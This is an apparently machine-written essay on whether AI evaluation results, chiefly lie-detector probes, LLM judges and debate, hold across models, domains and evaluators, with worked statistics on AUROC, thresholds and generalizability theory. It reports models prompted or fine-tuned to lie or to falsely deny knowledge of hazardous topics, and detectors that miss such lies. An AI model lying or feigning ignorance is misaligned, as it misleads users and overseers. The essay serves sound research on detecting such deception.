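# Transfer across models, task domains and evaluators as a test of AI evaluation results

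## Evaluation results and the settings they come from

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems need to know whether a system's answers are right and whether the system is honest about what it knows. Reading every answer is slow, and on a hard question the reader may not know enough to judge. Researchers have therefore built verification methods to do part of the checking. A verification method is any procedure that decides whether an AI system's output is correct, honest or acceptable. Examples include test programs that run a model's code, classifiers that look for signs of lying, and large language models that grade other models' work (LLM judges). Researchers usually test a new method on a few models, in one or two task domains, with one source of correct answers. A transfer test deliberately changes one or more of these and repeats the measurement to see whether the result holds.

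If a company announces only that its lie detector catches 90% of lies, readers don't know which model told the lies, what the lies were about, who judged them to be lies, or how suspicious a reply had to look before the detector flagged it. A detector tuned to one model may miss another model's lies, and a lie about a stock trade may not resemble a lie about geography.

Researchers also disagree about which replies count as lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, that a model lies when it makes a false statement it believes to be false. Belief is hard to observe, so researchers use working rules instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties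 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such replies are always deception in the sense that matters for safety. A model told to play a deceiver may only be acting a part, and a prompt can change what the model believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may be responding by reflex, without aiming to mislead her.

These doubts can change a reported result. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a public dataset in which the model Llama 3.3 70B seems to give wrong answers on purpose to avoid helping with hazardous questions. They had another model check the answers marked as correct, and it disagreed in 34% of the samples labelled as lies, against 13% of those labelled honest. If the checking model was right every time it disagreed, and the replies labelled as lies in those cases were in fact honest, a perfect detector would flag only 66 of every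 100 supposed lies. A detector that flagged 90 of them would be wrong about at least 24. The checking model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the problem affects published results.

The threshold for flagging a reply as a lie matters just as much. Many lie detectors are probes, small classifiers that score each reply using the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing the reply). Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in one dataset while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it, they found that the released code set the threshold differently from the paper's description. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the same lies, with their labels unchanged.

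### Settings and the two roles of an evaluator

A setting is the combination of models, task domain, evaluator and procedure under which researchers obtained a result. The procedure includes many small choices. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists, among others, the exact version of the model, how much randomness it uses in choosing words, its tools and computing budget, and the template that wraps each question. The 90% figure comes from one such combination, and any claim about lies in general is an inference from it.

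An evaluator is a person, panel, program or model that gives a verdict, either as part of the method being tested or as the standard for scoring that method. A test of debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, can involve both roles. Suppose the judge reads both sides of debates on 100 questions and picks a winner each time. A subject expert who took no part in the debates then marks the right answer to every question, and the judge turns out to have picked it 80 times. The judge is part of the verification method, since a debate produces no verdict without one, while the expert provides the labels against which researchers score the method.

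Changing the judge in a debate evaluation tests the method, while changing the expert who marks the judge's verdicts tests the measurement. Suppose the expert marks 80 of the judge's 100 verdicts correct. If a less careful judge takes over and the count falls to 70, debate has done worse, because its results depend on who is judging. If a second expert instead marks the original verdicts and the count falls to 70, the debates cannot have got worse, because the transcripts are the same. The two experts disagree on at least ten questions, so the original figure of 80 depended partly on which expert marked the answers.

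Carro and colleagues make a related distinction, based mainly on timing, between annotators, who label the test data beforehand, and evaluators, who assess outputs as they arrive. For a transfer test, how the verdict is used matters more than when it is given, since an expert may well mark the answers after the debates are over and still provide the reference standard.

A detector and the labels used to score it can depend on the same evidence. One of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried was an LLM judge that read a model's written reasoning and rated how likely the model was to be lying. It did far better than the other three on models trained to hide something. But to make sure that those models believed what they denied, the researchers had kept only the replies where the written reasoning showed the belief. The judge was reading the same text that had been used to select the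 replies, and Cooney and colleagues say that this explains part of its success. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found a similar problem in field studies of the polygraph, which often had no independent way of establishing who had lied. Some of the studies included cases whose outcome the examination itself had influenced.

### The basic measures

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 replies, of which 100 are lies and 900 are honest. It flags 90 of the lies and 180 of the honest replies. Its true positive rate, the share of lies it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of honest replies it flags, is 180 out of 900, or 20%. The company in the example gave only the true positive rate, which means very little alone, because a detector that flags 90% of replies at random also catches about 90% of lies.

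Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has its own trap. With so few lies about, a detector that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of lies classified correctly and the share of honest replies classified correctly:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

For the detector above that is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. Chance is 0.5.

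| Detector | Lies flagged (of 100) | Honest replies flagged (of 900) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 90 | 180 | 81% | 0.85 |
| Flags nine in ten at random | 90 | 810 | 18% | 0.50 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.50 |

All these figures depend on a threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three lies score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, and three honest replies score 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.38, the detector flags two lies and no honest replies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.50, it flags nothing because every score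 is below the threshold, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.50 even though the ranking is unchanged.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested a probe on 2,139 replies by Llama 3.3 70B to hazardous questions. Of these, 139 were lies, nearly all of them false claims not to know the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.936, which would count as excellent under the rough guide in *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial on medical tests. The threshold was not set on these replies. Instead, it was the score that only 1% of the model's replies to ordinary instructions exceed. All 139 lies scored below it, so the probe flagged none of them, and its balanced accuracy was 0.500.

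Resetting the threshold does not always fix such a detector, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including lax ones that no one would use in practice. When Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught as many as half of the lies on any of four models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe is an intermediate case. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide something, its median AUROC was 0.75 and its median balanced accuracy was 0.52, so some signal survived but the verdicts were close to useless. Balanced accuracy alone cannot show whether a detector moved to a new setting has lost its signal or has a misplaced threshold.

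How much the choice of threshold matters in practice depends on how rare lies are. The National Research Council considered an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, and a test with an AUROC of 0.90. A sensitive threshold flags eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees, while a strict one flags two spies and 39 loyal employees. Balanced accuracy is 0.82 for the sensitive threshold and 0.60 for the strict one, but an employer would learn little from either figure about what running the test would be like.

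Some later comparisons use correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (exactly in step). Spearman's version uses only rank order. With *n* items, and *d* the difference between an item's two ranks, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) when there are no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on general ability, and a detector's success on them ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Across 31 real models, Cooney and colleagues found correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector, between a model's general ability and how well the detector caught lies that prompts had induced. The detectors therefore tended to do better on more capable models, but with many exceptions. Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. If a grader gives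 every essay two marks more than an expert does, their marks correlate perfectly even though they never match.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same answer when someone repeats it. In AI evaluation, repeated measurements can differ because of factors such as the wording of the prompt, randomness in the model's replies, disagreement among graders and the choice of test questions. Evaluators can't learn much about a model from a measurement that comes out differently every time, so reliability is necessary. It is not sufficient, because a consistent measurement can still be wrong. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

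Construct validity is whether a measurement captures the property it is said to capture. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea for psychological tests, which often aim to measure traits that no one can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI, using the example of a model that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that the model can also do linear algebra exercises from a textbook is a small step, and anyone can check it. The inference to "human-expert mathematical reasoning" is much larger, because reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that researchers can measure only indirectly. Lying is also a construct, since it depends on what the model believes.

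One of the detectors in *The Geometry of Lies* shows how a measurement can be reliable without being valid. Al Zami and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play some characters who deny knowledge they have and others who are candid about what they know, and built the detector from the average difference in activations. On the hazardous questions, it caught 88% of the lies and had a balanced accuracy of 0.910. It is a fixed calculation, so it will give the same flags if it is run again on the same replies. But it also flagged 95% of the replies in which the model truthfully said it did not know, and none of those in which the model truthfully said it did. The detector was responding to the words of a denial, whether or not the denial was true. Its balanced accuracy was still high because only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies were denials, which kept the overall false positive rate to about 6%.

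Applying the same rates to a different mix of honest replies shows how a flaw in construct validity can go unnoticed in one setting and ruin the result in another. If half of the honest replies had been denials, the false positive rate would have been about 48% and the balanced accuracy 0.70. If all of them had been denials, the balanced accuracy would have been about 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

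A result has external validity if it holds outside the setting where researchers measured it. For example, the National Research Council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all of which concerned a specific incident, typically a mock crime, where it is clear what a truthful answer would be. Government agencies wanted to use the polygraph to screen staff with vague questions about their whole past. The council concluded that the polygraph performed well above chance on specific incidents, but that this did not justify claims about its accuracy in screening, which was almost certainly lower.

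Researchers often give no evidence that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models. The articles were published at leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, although the reviewers were not strict and accepted, for instance, the use of realistic tasks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty. These benchmarks measure what models can do, and papers on verification methods may be better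 or worse. The percentages also depend somewhat on who reviewed the articles. On a sample of 46 that were reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

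## Reproduction, replication and transfer

Suppose a team reports that its detector catches 90 of 100 lies that one model tells about geography. Another team can check the figure by running the original code on the original replies, which is a reproduction. It can test the detector on new lies about geography from the same model, which is a replication. Or it can change the model, the subject of the lies or the evaluator and measure again, which is a transfer test.

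| Check | What stays the same | What changes | What a different result can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Data, code and models | The people running the analysis | Coding errors, missing files, unreported settings |
| Replication | Models, domain, evaluator and procedure | The sample of questions and replies | Luck in the original sample |
| Transfer test | Everything except the part under test | The model, the domain or the evaluator | Dependence on the original setting |

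A reproduction that starts from saved replies should match the original almost exactly. If it doesn't, there is an error in the code or its description, as with the threshold of the Goldowsky-Dill probe. If the team has to query the model again, the replies will vary from run to run. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) therefore proposes a looser standard, which is to run the model many times with the same prompt and check whether the results have the same distribution as before.

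Many attempts to reproduce a result fail before there is a new result to compare with the original. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 85 articles about language models from two software engineering conferences. Of these, 18 used OpenAI models and came with research materials, but only five had materials complete enough to run. None of the five reproduced fully. Two seemed to reproduce in part and three not at all.

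A replication helps show whether the original result was due to chance. If the detector catches about 90% of lies, and the lies are independent, a detection rate measured on 100 of them has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so roughly 95% of replications should land within 8 points of the original. If the original rate was 90%, chance could easily explain a second result of 84%, but a result of 60% would need another explanation.

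Replication on fresh data won't expose a flaw that both samples share. For example, the detector in *The Geometry of Lies* that responded to denials could pass a replication and still fail a transfer test to a domain with many honest denials. But most transfer tests also use fresh data, so a small drop in performance may be due to chance. A team that also runs a replication in the original setting can better judge whether it is.

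### Conflicting official definitions

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that scientific fields use the two terms in different and sometimes contradictory ways, so readers can't tell from the term alone which check a paper reports. Its own definitions match the ones above. It adds a third term, generalizability, for how far results apply in other contexts or populations, which is what a transfer test measures.

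The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to agree with other sciences. The superseded version, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), quotes the international vocabulary of physical measurement, which defines reproducibility as agreement across different places, operators and measuring systems, similar to a transfer test.

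| Source | Reproducibility | Replicability |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Same data and code | New data, same scientific question |
| ACM, since 2020 | Different team, original authors' materials | Different team, its own materials |
| ACM, before 2020 | Different team, its own materials | Different team, original authors' materials |
| Measurement vocabulary | Different places, operators and instruments | Not defined in the passages ACM quotes |
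| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | Same model, new data | Same data, code and model |

ACM's distinction depends on who built the materials. A team that writes its own code can earn the "replicated" badge whether it tests the original model or another one, so the badge doesn't show whether the setting changed. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use a separate term, "robustness", for similar findings from the same data with a different model or prompt. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which describes an automated system for checking interpretability research, groups new models, new data and related tasks under "generalization", though new data from the original setting would only be a replication in the sense above.

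### Two accounts of replication

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes one study a replication of another, and their answers affect whether transfer tests count as a separate kind of check. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim, so that confidence in the claim must rise if the result is consistent with it and fall if it isn't. They reject the usual definition, that replicating a study means repeating its procedure, because no two studies are identical and events such as earthquakes and elections can't be rerun. If researchers would respond to a failure by saying only that the finding doesn't extend that far, they have run a generalizability test instead of a replication.

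Suppose the inventors of a lie detector claim that it works on Llama 3.3 70B, and another team tries it on a model from a different family. A failure wouldn't count against that claim, so the study is a generalizability test. If the inventors had claimed that their method detects lies by language models in general, a failure would count against the claim, and the same study would be a replication. On this account, a transfer test is a replication of a broader claim if someone made that claim and would have given it up if the test had failed.

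It's often unclear how broad a claim was meant to be. The original researchers can speak of language models in general until a test fails, then say they only meant Llama. Nosek and Errington therefore want researchers to commit in advance to whether a test counts as a replication, because people who already know the outcome can dismiss a failure as not really a replication and accept a success as a proper test.

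What counts as a replication can also change as researchers learn more. Otto Loewi showed that the vagus nerve in frogs releases a chemical that acts on the heart, but later attempts to repeat the experiment failed. Loewi had used winter frogs, while the failed attempts had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently. Once researchers knew this, they stopped counting the failures as replications. The same could happen with lie detectors. They tend to do better on more capable models, so a failure on a small model is weaker evidence against detectors in general.

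Munger, in *Against Replication*, objects that this approach redefines replication to reconcile the reality of social science with the tradition of natural science. Nosek and Errington accept an awkward consequence of the definition, that two people with different theories can disagree about whether the same study is a replication without either being mistaken.

Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, instead defines replication by the design of the original experiment. An experiment has several components, including its subjects, treatments, measurements and setting. Researchers treat some of these as random, meaning sampled from a larger population, and others as fixed. A replication draws a new sample of the random components to assess whether the experiment is reliable. Changing a fixed component, or sampling from a different population, makes the study an extension.

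On Machery's account, a transfer test is a replication only if the original researchers treated the part that changed as a sample from a larger population. A bold claim in the abstract isn't enough. For example, if a study drew five models from a list of 40 and meant its result to apply to the whole list, testing a sixth model from the list is a replication, but if the study was about Llama 3.3 70B itself, testing any other model is an extension. This condition is stricter than Nosek and Errington's, and it's hard to apply to AI evaluation because researchers often choose models for convenience, which leaves no identifiable population to resample.

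Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that Machery's account is too restrictive about what people can generalize from a replication and wrong about how random sampling relates to generalizability. Their objection has some force for verification methods. Even without sampling models at random, a team might have good reason to think that a test program will work on code from any model, because the program only runs the code and compares outputs.

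Other critics doubt that the account settles much. Matarese (2022), in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, calls it a misleading "semantic shift" that leaves a meaningful distinction between kinds of replication in place. The account has been easier to apply in some fields than in others. Halina (2021), in *Replications in Comparative Psychology*, applied it to research on what other primates understand about minds and found that genuine replications are common there. *A Crisis of Confusion*, a conference abstract from 2018, applied it to machine learning and concluded that the analogy with experimental replication was strained at best.

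A study can be a replication on one account and not on the other. A rerun on three new lies resamples the questions, so Machery would count it as a replication. But a detector that catches 90% of lies will miss at least one of three about 27% of the time, so a single miss would hardly change anyone's mind, and the rerun fails Nosek and Errington's test. A well-supported theory might also predict that a detector will work on a kind of model the original study never sampled. Nosek and Errington would call a test of that prediction a replication, while Machery would call it an extension.

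Calling a study a transfer test avoids some of this trouble, because the name depends on what the researchers deliberately changed, which readers can usually find in the methods section. How much the result should change belief in the original claim still depends on how broad that claim was.

### Frozen methods, refitted methods and conclusions

A team running a transfer test also has to decide what to carry to the new setting. It can freeze the method, keeping the same prompts, parameters and threshold. It can refit the method, keeping the procedure but retraining it or resetting its threshold. Or it can test only whether the qualitative conclusion holds, for example that debate helps judges.

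Suppose a detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in its original setting, compared with 0.70 for asking the model whether it lied. In a new domain, the frozen detector scores 0.52, the refitted detector scores 0.78, and asking the model scores 0.65. The frozen detector does not transfer, but the recipe for training it does, with some loss. A trained detector also still beats asking the model, but only for people who can refit it.

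Refitting a detector usually takes labelled examples of lies from the new setting, which most users don't have. A refitted method that passes is useful to someone who has those examples, but a frozen method that passes is also useful to a company that has never caught its model lying. If the team scores the refitted method on replies used in the refitting, the result will look better than it is.

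An intermediate option is to keep a detector's parameters and reset only its threshold. If the rule is to flag 1% of honest replies, this requires honest replies from the new setting but no lies. A new threshold can be enough to make a detector work again if it still ranks lies above honest replies. Failure after a full refit with plenty of data is therefore much stronger evidence against the recipe than failure of the frozen method, which leaves open whether the recipe is any good.

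Some methods can't be applied to another model unchanged. A probe computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of a model. Another model may have a different number of activations in that layer, and even if the number is the same, the 500th activation in one model may not correspond to the 500th in the other. Moving a probe to an unrelated model therefore normally means training a new one. An LLM judge that reads only text, or a test program that runs code, can be used on another model's output without changes. A comparison that describes both kinds of method as having "transferred" hides a large difference in what the user has to supply.

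Qualitative conclusions are the easiest to confirm because they can hold across a wide range of effect sizes. If debate raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 75% in one setting and from 80% to 82% in another, the claim that debate helps holds in both, but the benefit falls from 15 points to two. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) shows how much the choice of criterion matters in reproduction. Three language models recomputed the results of published studies. Depending on the model, the recomputed effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in 24% to 34% of studies, and within 0.20 in 50% to 58%. The qualitative conclusion matched in 80% to 83%.

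### Borderline cases

A team trying to reproduce a result may not know that the model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour without public disclosure. The provider may have changed the model itself, or only a safety filter or the model's hidden instructions. None of the nine providers they examined gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the system from the published safety evaluation.

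Even when a provider discloses an update, a researcher who recorded only the model's name may not be able to tell which version was tested. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 access points to language models every hour for more than four months. By comparing the probabilities reported for the next word fragment, it found 37 suspected changes at 29 access points. All but three of these changes affected models whose weights are public, which users might have expected to be stable. The effects can be large enough to matter. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models identical prediction tasks over 18 months and found that the error varied by 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5, though ordinary randomness may explain part of this variation.

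Rerunning a study after such an update is neither a reproduction, because the model is different, nor a proper transfer test, because the team doesn't know what changed. Angermeir and colleagues likewise found that studies with changed commercial models fit neither of ACM's definitions. If the result differs, the cause could be a bug or the update. A matching result is mildly encouraging, but gains on some items can offset losses on others. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes earlier research on "negative flips", cases where a new version does worse on particular items although its overall score has improved. Comparing the two sets of results item by item would reveal these changes.

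The same problem affects verification methods that use a hosted model as a judge. Such a method stays fixed only if the provider keeps that exact version available. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a researcher can check later that it is identical. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that nobody can repeat research on a model once its provider has retired it altogether. Another team can still reproduce the scoring if the replies were saved.

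A study that changes only the wording of a prompt is harder to classify, because prompts have different uses. If the prompt is a question to the model under test, and the claim covers any reasonable phrasing, the new wording is another sample and the study is a replication. If the prompt contains an LLM judge's marking instructions, changing it alters the verification method. If the old wording ordered the model to lie and the new wording gives it a reason to lie, the task has changed and the study is a transfer test.

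*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measthe consistency of the models' answers to questions about bird flu. It uses "repeatability" for consistency when the prompt is identical and "reproducibility" for consistency when the wording changes. Across 15 prompts, the two were statistically indistinguishable for Gemini 3 Flash but not for GPT-5. A team therefore can't assume that rewording prompts won't affect one model's consistency just because it had no detectable effect on another's.

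Nosek and Errington ask those who define replication as repeating a procedure whether a study done in English in the United States must use English materials when it is replicated with Tagalog speakers in the Philippines. They say this depends on whether the original claim should hold in both languages. With a lie detector, translating the questions is best treated as a test of transfer across domains, since the model may know less in Tagalog, and an answer that was a lie in English may be an honest mistake in translation. The team has to check again that the model gets each statement right when it has no reason to deceive. Otherwise it may count honest mistakes as lies that the detector missed.

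A second laboratory that reruns a debate study with its own judge may be doing either a replication or a transfer test. If both laboratories recruit judges from the same pool of crowd workers, the new judge is a fresh sample and the study is a replication. If the second laboratory uses a different language model as its judge, it has changed the evaluator, so the study is a transfer test. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticize an earlier comparison for overlooking this difference. It measured the variation among several language models against the variation within a single pool of crowd workers, and a single pool will vary less.

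Suppose the first laboratory's judge picks the right answer in 80 of 100 debates, and the second laboratory's judge does so in 70 of 100 new debates. The gap could come from the judge or from the debates. It could also be luck, since ten points is only about 1.6 standard errors with samples of this size. The laboratories can learn more by having each judge read both sets of transcripts. If the first judge scores about 80 on both sets and the second about 70 on both, the judges account for the gap. If both judges score about 80 on the old debates and 70 on the new ones, the new debates were harder to judge.

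## How many models, domains and evaluators a general claim needs

When two laboratories have both judges read both sets of debates, they are using a small crossed design. Researchers can extend this design by testing every combination of several models, domains and evaluators. They can then estimate how much the results change with each, and how far their average might be from the average in other settings. How many of each they need depends on how much the results vary and how general they want the claim to be.

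### Fixed and random factors

A factor is anything that differs between the results in a study, such as the model or the task domain. As in Machery's account of replication, some factors are random, meaning that the cases in the study stand for a larger population, and others are fixed. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* treats a factor as random if the researchers could swap their cases for any other set of the same size, and as fixed if their cases are the only ones they want to draw conclusions about.

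Suppose a detector catches 95% of one model's lies and 75% of another's. A company that uses only those two models can treat them as fixed, so its average of 85% is uncertain only because the number of replies is limited. A regulator who wants to know how well the detector works on language models in general has a sample of only two models, 20 points apart, so the same average has a standard error of about 10 points.

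One analysis can contain both fixed and random factors. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats models as fixed and questions as random. This makes sense for a leaderboard, whose readers care about those particular models but would accept other questions of the same kind. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that estimates for fixed groups apply only to the groups in the data. With a random factor, researchers also estimate how widely the groups vary, so they can make predictions about a group they haven't seen.

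### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory treats a test score as a true value plus a single error. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), by Lee Cronbach and colleagues, splits the error into parts with different causes, an approach that became known as generalizability theory. A student's essay mark, for example, might have been different with another rater or topic. The book calls the full set of acceptable conditions a universe, and the student's average mark across it the universe score.

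Researchers have to decide for themselves what belongs in the universe. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) gives the example of an investigator who accepts only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, while another investigator might choose a different group. The same marks can therefore be dependable for one purpose but not another.

Researchers first run a generalizability study to estimate each factor's variance component, the part of the variation in results that comes from that factor. They then use those estimates in a decision study to predict how precise other designs would be. The Stanford AIMS Lab applies this method to benchmarks where people or models grade the answers. If the graders disagree about which models are better, adding graders improves the ranking more than adding questions does.

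To apply the theory to a verification method, suppose researchers measure how many percentage points debate adds to a judge's accuracy. They can write each result as a sum:

gain = overall mean + model effect + domain effect + evaluator effect + remainder

The overall mean is the average gain across all the settings in the universe. The model effect is how far a particular model's average gain is above or below that mean, and the domain and evaluator effects are defined the same way. The remainder contains random noise and interactions, such as when a model benefits from debate only in law. Without repeated trials of the same combination, researchers can't separate the noise from the interaction among all three factors. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across benchmarks and languages, leaves out its three-way interaction for this reason.

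In a crossed design with *m* models, *d* domains and *e* evaluators, each model appears in the same number of results. The grand average therefore contains the simple average of the *m* model effects, and the variance of that average is the variance of the model effects divided by *m*. The same reasoning applies to domains and evaluators. The remainder is different for every combination, so its variance shrinks with the total number of combinations. If all these effects are independent, their variances add up:

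variance of the average = V(model)/*m* + V(domain)/*d* + V(evaluator)/*e* + V(remainder)/(*m* × *d* × *e*)

Adding models reduces only the model term and the remainder, so it does nothing about having too few domains.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, the mean gain from debate is 10 points. The standard deviation is 6 points across models, 8 across domains, 4 across evaluators (here, the judges who read the debates) and 5 for the remaining variation. The researchers test four models in three domains with two judges, which makes 24 combinations.

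The variance of the average is 36/4 + 64/3 + 16/2 + 25/24, or about 39.4, so the standard error is about 6.3 points. A 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from −2 to 22 points, so the researchers can't rule out that debate has no benefit on average.

The 24 results are not independent, because each domain accounts for eight of them. If debate works unusually well in one of the chosen domains, all eight of that domain's results will be too high. Treating the 24 results as independent would mean adding the four variances to get 141, dividing by 24 and taking the square root, which gives a standard error of 2.4. The interval would then run from 5 to 15, and the benefit would look more certain than it is.

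| Models | Domains | Judges | Combinations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 3 | 2 | 144 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 | 5.0 |

Doubling the number of domains helps more than testing six times as many models, and it requires a third as many combinations. With only three domains and two judges, the standard error would be 5.4 even with unlimited models. With six domains and three judges, four models are just enough for the confidence interval to exclude zero.

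A narrower claim needs less evidence. If the researchers draw conclusions only about these three domains and two judges, and treat only the models as a random sample, the original study has a standard error of about 3.2. If they treat the models as fixed too, the standard error is at most 1.0.

The formula simplifies interactions, but this has little effect on the standard error here. An interaction between domain and judge is the same for all four models, so its variance is divided only by six, the number of combinations of domain and judge. If all the remaining variance came from this interaction, the standard error would rise from 6.3 to 6.5.

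### Predicting the result in one new setting

An organization thinking of adopting debate cares less about the average gain than about the gain with its own model, domain and judge. If these are a random draw from the same universe, their effects don't average out, so the four variances apply in full. Adding the uncertainty about the mean gives a standard deviation of √(141 + 39.4), or about 13.4 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the measured gain will be negative in about 23% of new settings. A 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the result in one new setting, runs from −16 to 36 points.

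Further testing would hardly narrow this range. Even if the researchers knew the mean exactly, the standard deviation would still be 11.9 and the gain would still be negative about 20% of the time. To narrow it, they would have to find out what the settings where debate fails have in common.

Statisticians who combine the results of many medical studies face the same problem. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that reporting only the mean of varied effects is highly misleading, and they propose a simple prediction interval:

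mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effect between studies and SE is the standard error of the mean. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. Higgins and colleagues applied this to 14 studies of whether people with eating disorders find it harder to switch between tasks. The average difference from healthy controls was about 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.53, which is strong evidence of an average difference. The prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so a new study might find no difference.

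With 14 studies the multiplier is about 2.2, but with three it is 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes using the t distribution as an ad hoc adjustment and notes that the interval also assumes normally distributed effects. A few domains where debate backfires badly would violate that assumption, and three or four domains are too few to check it.

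### Variance components in AI evaluation

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a statistical guide to benchmarks. The guide distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. The questions are therefore a fixed factor in benchmark accuracy and a random factor in generalized accuracy.

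Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They analysed the answers with generalized linear mixed models, which relate the chance of a correct answer to the model's ability and the question's difficulty, treating difficulty as random. According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work, the confidence intervals were wider for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar questions beyond the benchmark, because they account for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. Two models can therefore differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond even when the evidence doesn't show which is better at questions of that kind.

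Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that this method makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. The method is valid for generalized accuracy. A mixed model gave similar estimates with narrower intervals, but it makes more assumptions about the data.

The mixed model also separated inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacies question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Repeating each question would therefore help more in the fallacies task, and adding questions would help more in the tables task. These findings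 don't extend to new domains, because generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark.

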